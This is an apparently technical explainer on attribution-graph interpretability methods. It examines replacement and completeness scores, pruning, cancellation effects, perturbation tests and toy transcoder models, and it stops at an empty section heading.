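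Approximating attention adds another source of error at every layer. In a standard local replacement model, the attention layers add no errors of their own because they use the original weights and patterns. With Lorsa, the difference between the true attention output and its reconstruction has to go into an error term or remain uncorrected. When Kamath and colleagues tried multi-token transcoders and attention-output SAEs, errors built up in the residual stream until error nodes dominated the graphs, so they settled on residual-stream SAEs.

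It is unclear how far complete replacement models avoid the same problem. Neuronpedia's introduction to the graphs gives neither the reconstruction error of the Lorsa layers nor a rate of agreement with Qwen3-1.7B. Measuring that rate would require running the model with every MLP and attention layer replaced and no error terms. Comparing it with the agreement rate when only the MLPs are replaced, on the same prompts, would show how much accuracy the model loses when attention is replaced too.

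## Measuring how much of the computation runs through features

Researchers can trace the features in an attribution graph back to earlier causes, but they can't do this for its error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at input tokens rather than error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output.

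### Adding up the paths

The calculation starts from the edge weights, which can be negative because a feature can suppress a later one as well as activate it. Researchers take their absolute values and divide each by the total going into the same node:

A(v, u) = |w(u→v)| / Σ |w(u′→v)|

Here w(u→v) is the weight of the edge from u to v, and the sum is over all inputs to v. In an earlier example, a feature for saying "Austin" received 3 from a Texas feature, 0.5 from the token "capital" and 1.5 from an error node. Their shares are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3.

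The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The matrix A contains all the paths with one edge, A² sums those with two edges, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is therefore

B = A + A² + A³ + …

The series ends at the longest path, because edges only run forwards through the model. Multiplying I + A + A² + … by I − A, where I is the identity matrix, leaves just I, since all the other terms cancel. This gives

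B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

so a single matrix inversion does the work of listing every path.

For the output logit t, the entry B(t, v) is also the probability that a random walk backwards from t passes through node v. At each step, the walk moves to one of the current node's inputs, chosen with probability equal to that input's share. It stops at a node without inputs, which must be a token or an error node.

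The replacement score R is the probability that the walk ends at a token:

R = Σ B(t, token)

For completeness, let f(v) be the share of node v's input that comes from tokens and features. Then

C = Σ B(t, v) f(v) / Σ B(t, v)

Both sums run over the features and the logit, which has a weight of 1. Zhuo and colleagues define the scores this way for a single logit, the model's top prediction. Ameisen and colleagues allow several logits and weight them by their probabilities.

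### A worked example

Suppose a graph has one token, two features and a logit, with these input shares:

| Node | From the token | From feature 1 | From feature 2 | From error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.8 | – | – | 0.2 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 0.7 | – | 0.3 |
| Logit | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Feature 2 affects the logit only directly, so its influence is 0.6. Feature 1 has a direct path worth 0.3 and a path through feature 2 worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which makes 0.72 in total. All of the token's influence runs through feature 1, so the replacement score is

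R = 0.72 × 0.8 = 0.576

The remaining 0.424 comes from error nodes: 0.144 through feature 1, 0.18 through feature 2 and 0.1 directly.

The completeness score is

C = (1 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.72 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.72) = 1.896 / 2.32 ≈ 0.82

This calculation leaves out the token and the error nodes, which have no inputs. A program that calculated f(v) as one minus the input from errors would give these nodes a value of 1. Including them would add 1 to both the top and the bottom of the fraction and raise the score to 0.87, although the graph would explain no more of the computation. Two papers' scores could therefore differ by a few hundredths because their software treats these nodes differently.

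### Why the two scores differ

A walk can reach an error node only once, because it stops there. The average number of steps into error nodes is therefore 1 − R. Completeness is the share of all steps that don't lead into an error node, so

C = 1 − (1 − R) / n

where n is the average number of steps in a walk. In the example, n is 2.32, and 1 − 0.424 / 2.32 again gives 0.82.

Completeness reflects the error introduced at a typical step, while replacement reflects the error accumulated along whole paths. If every node gets 20 per cent of its input from errors, completeness is 0.8 however deep the graph is. Replacement is 0.64 if every path has two steps and 0.33 if every path has five.

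### Published scores

Ameisen and colleagues report both scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which their 18-layer model completes with "telephone". They compare a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that has 10 million features with a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) that has 10 million in total. Zhuo and colleagues scored their four CLTs on 100 prompts, and Draye and colleagues give approximate figures for CLTs on two small models.

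| Source | Model | Transcoder | Prompts | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | CLT | 1 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | PLTs | 1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | CLT, Cross-Layer TopK | 100 | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | CLT, JumpReLU | 100 | 0.589 | 0.897 |
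| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | CLT, Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 100 | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | CLT, Per-Layer TopK | 100 | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | CLT | Summary for both models | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |

On the "telephone" prompt, the CLT and the PLTs have almost the same completeness but very different replacement scores. The formula above suggests that most of this gap comes from longer walks in the PLTs' graph, and little of it from larger errors at each step. If Ameisen and colleagues average completeness in the same way as Zhuo and colleagues, the walks have about 2 steps in the CLT's graph and 2.9 in the PLTs'. With walks as short as the CLT's, the PLTs would have had a replacement score of about 0.57 instead of 0.37.

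On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders (PLTs). Across 260 short prompts from pretraining-style text, moving from PLTs to CLTs improved the scores more than any other change of method. Adding features also improved them substantially, with diminishing returns.

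Path length also matters when comparing models. Cross-Layer TopK on Qwen has about the same replacement score as Anthropic's CLT on the "telephone" prompt, but its completeness is 0.10 higher. The averages imply walks of roughly four steps on Qwen. Less is missing at each step, but there are twice as many steps. (One prompt is a weak basis for comparing the two models, so this shows only how such scores can arise.)

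The choice of prompts affects the averages too. Zhuo and colleagues kept a prompt only if Qwen predicted the next token correctly with a confidence below about 82 per cent. The token also had to be rare in the pretraining text and could not appear in the prompt. Draye and colleagues show a GPT-2 graph for "The opposite of 'large' is" with a replacement score of 0.77, close to their summary figure. This prompt is much simpler than most text, however.

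GPT-2 has unusually large activations at the first token, which can distort the results. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put an extra token before each prompt and excluded it from the graph.

### The cost of pruning

An unpruned graph can have millions of edges, far too many to read. Ameisen and colleagues prune it in two steps:

1. They rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones until these account for 80 per cent of the total.
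2. They recalculate the influence of the nodes that remain. Each edge's score is its share of the target's input multiplied by the target's influence, and they keep the top edges until these account for 98 per cent of the total.

Pruning typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues describe the pruning thresholds as arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the graphs manageable. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method, lists the same two thresholds as defaults.

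When researchers score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors. In the worked example, removing feature 2 turns its 0.6 share of the logit's input into error. Assuming this contribution has the same sign as the existing error, the logit then gets 0.3 of its input from feature 1 and 0.7 from errors. The replacement score falls from 0.576 to 0.24, and the completeness score falls from 0.82 to 0.42.

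Ameisen and colleagues show the drawback on a real graph for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which their model completes with "SG".

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Removing the first 99 nodes, from 236 down to 137, lowered completeness by 0.04. Removing the last 28, from 55 down to 27, lowered it by 0.12. Pruning at first removes nodes that have little effect, but by the default threshold each further removal lowers completeness much more. At that threshold, 30 per cent of the input to the graph's nodes, weighted by influence, comes from errors or pruned features.

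Researchers accept this drawback because reading a graph is slow. According to *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, which cites a Neuronpedia podcast, an experienced person needs about two hours to read the graph for one prompt.

The diagrams readers usually see are even smaller. Ameisen and colleagues combine features with similar roles into labelled groups and show only the most interesting ones. They deliberately do not score these diagrams, which omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem. A replacement score of 0.61 for a full graph therefore does not measure how much of the computation the published diagram covers.

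### Credit for contributions that cancel out

The most serious problem with the scores is that they use absolute values. Suppose a feature receives +10 from one earlier feature, −10 from another, and +1 from an error node. The contributions from the two features cancel, so the net input comes entirely from the error node. But the features account for 20 of the 21 units of absolute input, so 95 per cent of the input counts as explained.

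Cancellation can even give a bad transcoder a higher score than one with a smaller error. Suppose an MLP adds 2 to a later feature's pre-activation, and this is the feature's only input. If the transcoder's features add 10, the error term has to contribute −8, and the features account for 10/18, or 56 per cent, of the total absolute contribution. A transcoder that always returned zero would have an error of only 2, but would score zero.

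Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative edges to zero instead of taking absolute values. In this example that would be worse, because the error node's −8 would disappear and the features would get 100 per cent of the credit.

Cancellation can also lower a score unfairly. If one error node contributes +3 and another −3, they have no net effect on the next feature, but both count as unexplained input.

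The same problem affects pruned graphs. Lindsey and colleagues add a removed feature's contribution to the error node at the same layer and token before taking absolute values. Suppose a node receives 5 from one feature, −2 from another and +2 from an error node. Features account for 7/9, or 78 per cent, of its input. Pruning the second feature adds its −2 to the error node's +2, which cancels the error and raises the features' share to 100 per cent, even though the graph now shows one feature fewer.

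These are constructed cases, and cancellation may be much milder in real graphs. Researchers could check by reporting both the net contribution of the error nodes to each important feature and their absolute share. If the two usually agreed, the problem would matter little.

### More features and shorter paths

Transcoders can also score higher simply by having more active features. Zhuo and colleagues' JumpReLU transcoder had the worst reconstruction of their four transcoders, but its replacement score was 0.589, higher than Per-Layer TopK's 0.577. They attribute this to JumpReLU having about a quarter more active features per token, which gives influence more paths through features.

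Taking absolute values could produce this effect. If features contribute 4 to a node and an error contributes 2, the features' share is 67 per cent. Adding two features that contribute +3 and −3 raises the share to 83 per cent without changing the net input or the error.

The number of active features is probably not the whole explanation. Cross-Layer BatchTopK had fewer active features and a higher FVU than Per-Layer TopK, but its replacement score was almost identical, at 0.578. Unlike Per-Layer TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK can give more features to difficult layers, which may have helped them. The scores of JumpReLU and Per-Layer TopK also differ by only 0.012, on 100 prompts and without error bars. A fair test would compare transcoders with the same number of active features.

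A graph made from all the original neurons has no error nodes, so it scores 1 on both measures, however hard it is to read. The scores are therefore informative only alongside L0 and some measure of interpretability, which is why Lindsey and colleagues plot replacement against L0.

The replacement score also favours short paths. If a chain has seven steps and each step gets 5 per cent of its input from errors, the score is 0.95⁷, or about 0.70. If a CLT replaces the chain with a single step that also gets 5 per cent of its input from errors, the score is 0.95. The score rises by the same amount whether the CLT removes repetition or skips steps that the model depends on.

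The replacement score is stricter than reconstruction error in one respect. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a transcoder gets credit under reconstruction error for everything its skip connection passes on, including earlier errors, but under the replacement score only for what came from earlier features.

### Attention that the scores ignore

Freezing attention patterns does not lower either score, because an edge through an attention head counts as fully explained even if nobody knows why the head attended where it did.

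The clearest case is a transformer with attention layers but no MLPs. It has no transcoders, so its attribution graph has no error nodes. Every path in the graph runs from a token to a logit, and both scores are exactly 1 on every prompt. But on the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the graph would still not show why the model copied "Sally".

Zhuo and colleagues' filter happens to exclude many prompts on which a graph could have a high score and still be of little use. It removes prompts in which the next token has already appeared, which rules out simple copying and multiple-choice questions whose answer is a letter printed next to an option. Including these prompts would not necessarily lower the average score, but it would make the average a worse guide to how useful the graphs are.

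Direct paths from tokens to the output count towards the replacement score although they pass through no features. If a transcoder always returned zero, the score would be the share of the logit's input that comes straight from the tokens, which could be well above zero. Researchers could report this baseline for each prompt to show how much the features add.

### Scores and output agreement

A full replacement model can match the original model's predictions more closely even as the replacement score falls. Lindsey and colleagues trained skip PLTs for GPT-2 further, using a loss that combined reconstruction error with the KL divergence between the full replacement model and the original. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20. The FVU hardly changed, rising from 0.226 to 0.23, and the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

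The features had apparently learned to produce a better final output without taking over more of the computation from the error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues tried only one such method, and they suggest that putting more weight on reconstruction might have given a better result. Still, their experiment shows that agreement and coverage can move in opposite directions, so researchers need to measure both.

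Draye and colleagues tried training directly on the replacement score and got unstable, noisy results. Even if such training were stable, it could improve the score through the weaknesses described above, for example by producing features whose large contributions cancel. Reconstruction error is a safer training target because it penalises a large wrong contribution even if another term cancels it later.

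### Scores that depend on ablation

Before attribution graphs, researchers usually scored a circuit by keeping it intact and disrupting the rest of the model. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) illustrates the method with subject-verb agreement. Researchers run the original model on "The keys on the cabinet", which takes "are", but replace the activations on every edge outside the circuit with those from "The key on the cabinet", which takes "is". If the model still predicts "are", the circuit counts as faithful.

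The result depends on what replaces the missing activations. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes a part of a model that outputs the same non-zero value on every prompt in a task. If a circuit leaves this part out, setting its output to zero can ruin the model's performance and give the circuit a very bad score. Using its output from another prompt instead changes nothing, because the value is the same, so the circuit gets a very good score. Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that such scores were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method, as Ameisen and colleagues note.

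The replacement and completeness scores avoid this problem because researchers calculate them from the edge weights without ablating anything. But the scores do not show whether removing a node would have the effect that its influence suggests. Testing that requires perturbing the original model. The scores also depend on choices such as how to treat negative edges, source nodes and pruned features. Papers that publish scores should state these choices, just as papers on ablation should state what replaced the missing activations.

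### How often the graphs are useful

A person can also judge directly whether a graph explains the model's answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, estimates that Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

This figure accounts for problems that the scores miss, such as unexplained attention and uninterpretable features. However, it is an informal estimate by the method's developers, on prompts they chose. They may have avoided prompts on which they expected the method to fail, which would make the figure too high for ordinary text, or picked unusually difficult ones, which would make it too low. A more accurate transcoder than the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model the paper studies, might also give a higher figure.

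## Perturbation tests of the replacement model

The error terms make a local replacement model agree with the original on its prompt, however well the transcoders work. To test whether the two models compute their outputs in the same way, researchers have to perturb both and compare the effects. In the earlier scalar example, 2x² and 1.7x + 0.3 both equal 2 at x = 1, and the difference between them appears only when x changes.

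Researchers can change a feature in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the attribution graph predicts. They can also make the same change in the local replacement model and compare the two models' internal states. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out, the features belong to the transcoder, but the effect of manipulating them comes from the original model. An explanation can therefore fail the test, which would be impossible if researchers looked only at the replacement model.

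### Changing a feature in the original model

The original model has no transcoder features, so researchers change its MLP outputs instead. To multiply the activation of feature i by M, they replace the MLP output y(ℓ) with

y′(ℓ) = y(ℓ) + (M − 1) zᵢ dᵢ(ℓ)

where zᵢ is the feature's activation and dᵢ(ℓ) is its decoder vector for layer ℓ. Setting M to 0 removes the feature's contribution, which is called ablation. Setting it to −1 reverses the contribution, and setting it to 2 doubles it.

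A feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) writes to many layers, so adding a change in the feature to each layer's MLP output as the model runs can count one effect twice. Suppose the first MLP adds 1 to the stream, and the second adds half of the stream's value, 0.5. A CLT can represent both steps with one feature that writes 1 to the first layer and 0.5 to the second. Doubling the feature should double the total from 1.5 to 3. But if researchers add the extra 1 at the first layer, the second MLP already adds 1 instead of 0.5. Adding the feature's extra 0.5 as well brings the total to 3.5. The error grows with depth, and with two more layers like the second, the change would be twice as large as it should be.

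Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers and calculate y′(ℓ) for each layer in it from the recorded outputs.
3. Run the model again with the MLP outputs in that range fixed at the calculated values. The MLPs after the range respond normally, while attention patterns stay as recorded.

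In the example, constrained patching over both layers fixes their outputs at 2 and 1, which gives the correct total of 3.

The drawback is that the experimenter must choose where the range ends. If a feature in layer 1 changes and the range ends at layer 5, a feature in layer 3 will respond, but its effect on the MLP outputs of layers 4 and 5 is lost because those outputs are fixed. If the range covered every layer, all the MLP outputs would be fixed and the experiment could not test how the model responds.

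Varying the end layer can also provide a test. In the acronym example that ends in "DAG", the "Analytics" features act mostly through features in layer 13 and later for saying parts of the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the range extended further, because a longer range stops more of those later features from passing the change on.

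The alternative is iterative patching, which recalculates the features inside the range as the change spreads. It captures the effects that constrained patching overwrites, but it computes them with the transcoder, whose accuracy is in question. Errors also build up because the method repeatedly encodes and decodes the stream. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking a graph because it is simpler and more precise.

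Neither method, as they use it, tests how a change would affect attention. Their experiments freeze the attention patterns in the original model too, so a feature that works mainly by redirecting attention will appear to do very little.

### Why direct effects prove little

Suppose that, according to a graph, feature A activates feature B, B activates feature C, and C makes a particular word more likely. Suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B, because the edge from A to B is the product of A's decoder vectors, some fixed attention weights and B's encoder vector, and the experiment multiplies the same quantities. Ameisen and colleagues say the result is guaranteed if the patching range ends at B's layer. A transcoder with meaningless features would also pass this test.

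C may not weaken as predicted. The original model has no feature B to pass the change on, so the prediction holds only if the model's own MLP neurons respond to the altered stream by changing their output in roughly the way the transcoder does.

Such a test can support a graph without confirming every detail, as it did for the sum 36 + 59. Haiku's graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the whole last-digit path weakened and the size paths stayed mostly intact. Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, Haiku answered 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6. The tests supported the separation between the paths more strongly than the exact arithmetic.

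In its GPT-2 replication, Goodfire instead interpreted each feature by adding up its decoder vectors and calculating how much they directly raised or lowered the logit of every possible year. This gives the feature's direct effect on the output but leaves out its effects through later MLPs.

Some results were still puzzling. One influential feature was most active before the larger numbers in a sequence, yet it could promote the year 62 when the input year was 90. Goodfire suggests that the mismatch might come from looking at a feature's output in isolation.

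### Ablating every feature on 20 prompts

Case studies test a few interesting claims. For a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the change in each later feature's activation as a share of its original value. They compared these changes with the ablated feature's influence on each later feature, which is the total strength of all paths between the two. They applied constrained patching to the ablated feature's own layer and the next two.

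The Spearman correlation between influence and effect was 0.72, where 1 means the two rank orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. In the three plotted examples, few pairs of features had high influence but no effect, or low influence but a large effect. Influence is therefore a reasonable guide to which features affect each other.

The correlation of 0.72 is weaker evidence that the graph describes the right mechanism, because it combines direct effects with effects over longer paths. Direct effects are nearly guaranteed, and features that read the stream only a layer or two after the ablated one receive little else. Effects over longer paths are a harder test. A separate correlation for feature pairs without a direct edge would be more informative.

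The comparison also ignores signs, because influence uses absolute values. If the graph showed one feature activating another, but the first suppressed the second in the original model, the pair could still count as a success. A rank correlation doesn't test whether the predicted sizes are right, either.

In a related test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how much each ablation changed the model's predictions. A feature's influence on the output predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. This supports pruning graphs by influence, since removing features with little influence tends to change the model's predictions little.

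### Perturbing both models

The most demanding test compares the whole internal state of the original model with that of the local replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both models at a single token, then subtracted each model's unperturbed activations to see what had changed. They held error terms constant in the replacement and froze attention patterns in both models, but let the replacement's features switch on or off in response to the perturbation.

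The researchers tried three kinds of perturbation: adding a random direction to the residual stream, adding a feature's encoder vector, and changing a feature in an earlier layer. They consider the last the most realistic. The model may hardly use a random direction, while the replacement model is especially sensitive to encoder vectors.

One layer after the perturbation, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Cosine similarity measures only whether the changes point the same way. The squared error also depends on their sizes. If c is the cosine similarity and r is the size of the replacement's change divided by the size of the original's, then

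normalised error = 1 + r² − 2rc

assuming the error is measured relative to the original's squared change. With c = 0.8 and equal sizes, the error is exactly 0.4, so the published figures could come entirely from differences in direction. (They are also consistent with a replacement whose change is 60 per cent as large as the original's.) An error of 1 is what a replacement would get by not changing at all. If its change had exactly the right direction but was three times as large as the original's, its error would be 4.

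A cosine similarity of 0.8 is far above chance, since two random vectors with thousands of entries have a cosine close to zero, but chance may be too easy a baseline. If the comparison uses the residual stream, both models carry the perturbation forward and add their responses to it. Suppose the perturbation has length 1 and the original model's MLP responds with a perpendicular change of length 0.75. A replacement whose features did not respond would still have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and an error of 0.36. To show how much the transcoder contributes, researchers could compare only the changes in MLP outputs, or report the score of a replacement with its feature activations frozen.

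Agreement worsens over later layers. The direction of the change drifts gradually, but its size can be badly wrong, which Ameisen and colleagues call "catastrophically detrimental". The frozen normalisation denominators discussed earlier may be the cause.

Larger dictionaries had lower reconstruction error on ordinary text, but they were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the MLP's response to a perturbation and worse at predicting its size. A transcoder can therefore get better at reproducing an MLP's output on familiar inputs without getting better at predicting how the MLP responds to a change. This is a serious problem for plans to make replacement models faithful just by making them bigger.

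Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) had similar cosine scores to CLTs. Because squared error depends on the size of the perturbation, Ameisen and colleagues scaled each perturbation to change the next layer by a constant proportion before comparing squared errors. PLTs had lower squared error one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest PLT models it then grew slightly faster over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that CLTs may benefit from shorter paths, which leave fewer steps at which errors can build up. The difference is too small to give much reason to prefer either type for mechanistic faithfulness.

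### Why the case studies usually succeed

Interventions in the case studies usually have the expected effects, which is surprising if agreement deteriorates so quickly. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this apparent conflict and suspect that several factors explain it. In their accounts of the case studies, they describe three choices that would make success more likely.

Researchers usually perturb a whole group of features with similar roles, such as the six for saying a word that starts with D. Errors in the predictions for individual features can then partly cancel. If each of six features had a predicted effect of 1 and an independent error of 1, the group would have a predicted effect of 6 and a typical error of only about 2.4. A successful experiment therefore supports the role of the group but not the individual edges in the graph. The grouping also depends on the researchers' judgement.

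They also try several end layers for constrained patching and use the one with the largest effect. Searching is reasonable because the method overwrites some effects whichever end layer is chosen, but the best of several results will look stronger than a typical one. Researchers could account for this by choosing the layer on one set of prompts and testing it on another, or by running the same search on random features for comparison.

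The third choice is steering strength. Setting a feature to zero often changes the output too little, so Ameisen and colleagues typically set features to the negative of their original values, or to several times that. In the acronym example, reversing "say _A" had only a minor effect, but multiplying it by −5 had a clear effect. When they add a feature that was not active on the prompt, they often use an activation well above its normal range.

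Their explanation is that the features play the expected roles but the interventions capture those roles incompletely. This implies that other parts of the model carry some of the same information. For example, other features could switch on and compensate for the one researchers suppressed. Strong steering can overcome this, but it also takes the model further from the state the graph describes. An effect that appears only at five times the original strength is therefore weak evidence about what the feature contributed to the original answer.

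The two sets of results also come from tests with different standards. A case study checks only the sign of an effect, such as whether suppressing Texas features makes "Austin" less likely, while the comparison of internal states requires the right change in thousands of numbers at once. In that comparison, the replacement model also predicts the direction of a change better than its size, so it makes sense that a test of direction succeeds more often. Ameisen and colleagues call their case-study validation "very coarse" and say that a graph should ideally predict the effect of any feature at any layer on any other.

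### Swapping facts in Gemma 2 2B

Other groups have intervened on features from open transcoders, and one study is large enough to give meaningful success rates. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran 44,596 interventions on Gemma 2 2B, using a public CLT with about 2.5 million features. (Paulo also contributed to the joint report with Anthropic, so the study is separate from the original work but not from everyone involved in developing the method.)

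They grouped the features in each attribution graph by their responses to a few related prompts. One group might respond to "Texas", and another might be active just before the model says "Austin". They then tried to swap one fact for another. On a prompt about the capital of the state containing a given city, they suppressed the features for that city, its state and its capital, and amplified the corresponding features from another state's graph. They counted a swap as successful if the model's continuation contained the first token of the new answer.

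For comparison, they repeated the swaps with random features, matching the number of features in each layer.

| Question | Swaps | Success with labelled features | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
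| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The gap between labelled and random features is strong evidence that the labelled features affect the answer as their labels suggest. Birardi and Paulo let the attention patterns change, so the direct effects were not guaranteed, as they would have been with frozen patterns. The success rates also vary widely, with nearly four-fifths for the book questions and less than one-fifth for the paintings.

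Features chosen for their high influence in the graph had success rates of only 4.2 per cent on capitals and 4.4 per cent on books. Many of these features probably handle what the two prompts have in common, such as the request for a capital, so changing them would not lead the model to a particular new answer. Influence indicates how much a feature matters on a prompt, but researchers still have to find out what the feature represents.

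The rates are generous because they describe the best of several attempts rather than a single planned intervention. For each swap, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of the three kinds of feature, and if the default strength of 20 failed, they searched for a better one. The random features received the same kind of search, so the comparison with them is still fair. Birardi and Paulo also added the features' decoder vectors to the residual stream at all the later layers, which risks counting effects twice. Double counting makes steering stronger, so part of the success may come from effects larger than the graph describes.

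More importantly, the rates combine easy and difficult tests. Amplifying features for saying "Austin" until the model outputs "Austin" mostly confirms a direct effect, whereas if researchers change only the city and the model outputs the new capital, the change has passed through the intermediate steps. The headline rate counts a swap as successful if any combination of city, state and capital changes worked. Separate rates for changing each one alone would be much better evidence of whether the model follows the steps in the graph.

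Swaps into the Dallas prompt worked about as well with human-labelled features (38 of 49 source states) as with automatically labelled ones (40 of 49). The human-labelled Dallas graph used only 21 features, while the automatic version used 458. A small, readable part of a graph can therefore be enough to control an answer, even if it leaves out much of the computation.

### A test of rhyme planning

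Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, got much weaker results when testing a different behaviour. The companion paper to *Circuit Tracing* had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme before it starts a line of poetry. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active on the newline token. Suppressing them and adding features for another word changes the end of the line, but only when this is done at that newline. In a test on 25 poems, adding a planned word made Haiku end the line with it 70 per cent of the time.

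Jacopin tried this type of intervention on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The experiments used six open CLTs and several rhyme families, in seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. In all seven, steering worked at only one position, which was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyming word. Steering at the newline had no effect on the rhyme.

Only two of the seven combinations had an effect large enough to change the text in practice. The probability of the added word rose to 0.48 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.85 in Llama 3.2 1B. It reached 0.009 in one Qwen3 combination and stayed below 0.00001 in the other four. Even the two clear successes don't test a multi-step mechanism, because a feature that promotes a word and acts just before it has a direct path to the output.

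The results also depended heavily on choices that have little to do with the original model. The best steering strength ranged from 1 to 25, and in one combination, replacing a single added feature changed the increase in probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. A low success rate may therefore mean researchers picked the wrong feature, and one successful example is weak evidence of how often the method works.

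Jacopin also let the models write the full line to check whether the newline could still affect the rest of it. Steering at the newline made the added word the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples but did not change the rhyme six words later.

This does not test attribution graphs directly, because Jacopin had no graphs for these CLTs and instead chose features by the words their decoder vectors promote. That method favours features for saying a word immediately and could miss features for planning one. Hanna and Ameisen did use transcoder circuits and, according to Jacopin, reproduced rhyme planning on Qwen3 models. Ameisen also led the work on *Circuit Tracing*, so their result is not fully independent of it.

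A final experiment used no transcoders, so its result did not depend on which features they had learned. Jacopin replaced the entire residual stream at the newline, in every layer, with the stream from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. This should have transferred any plan stored there, but the rhyme changed in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The most likely explanation is that these small models rarely plan their rhymes at the newline. If so, there would usually have been no plan to steer, even with a perfectly faithful transcoder.

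## How a transcoder can match outputs by a different mechanism

A transcoder can produce the same outputs as its MLP by different steps, like the two ways of multiplying described earlier. The perturbation tests can show that a replacement responds differently from its original, but they rarely show what it does instead, because nobody knows the true mechanism of a language model. Researchers have therefore studied transcoders of small networks whose mechanisms they chose themselves.

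### Memorising a repeated input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses a network that returns the absolute value of every number in its input. It needs two ReLU neurons for each number, one for positive values and one for negative values:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this network with a tanh penalty learns features that almost exactly match these neurons.

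Olah then made a single input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), much more common than the others. The original network treats p like any other input. But when p made up 5 per cent of the data, the transcoder learned a feature specifically for it:

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

This "datapoint feature" is active on p and writes p to the output. The transcoder has memorised something that the original network never did.

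The sparsity penalty favours the datapoint feature because it does alone what the original mechanism needs three active features to do on p. How much this reduces the total penalty depends on how often p appears and how heavily training penalises active features. This fits Olah's finding, from varying both factors, that their product determined whether datapoint features formed.

The three ordinary features must also stay inactive on p, or the output would be too large. In Olah's transcoder, their encoder vectors had rotated to keep them inactive. As a made-up example, suppose the datapoint feature's activation is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), and the feature for positive x₁ reads x₁ − 0.75x₂ − 0.75x₃ instead of x₁, with matching changes for x₂ and x₃.

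| First three inputs | Original's output | Transcoder's output | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0) | The x₁ feature |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | The datapoint feature |
| (0.8, 0.8, 0) | (0.8, 0.8, 0) | (0.2, 0.2, 0) | The x₁ and x₂ features |

The transcoder gets the third input badly wrong. If such inputs are rare in training, though, they add little to the average reconstruction error.

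Datapoint features can be correct, because language models memorise some texts and a faithful transcoder should represent that. But a feature for a repeated passage might exist either because the model memorised the passage or because the transcoder did.

### Matching the Jacobian

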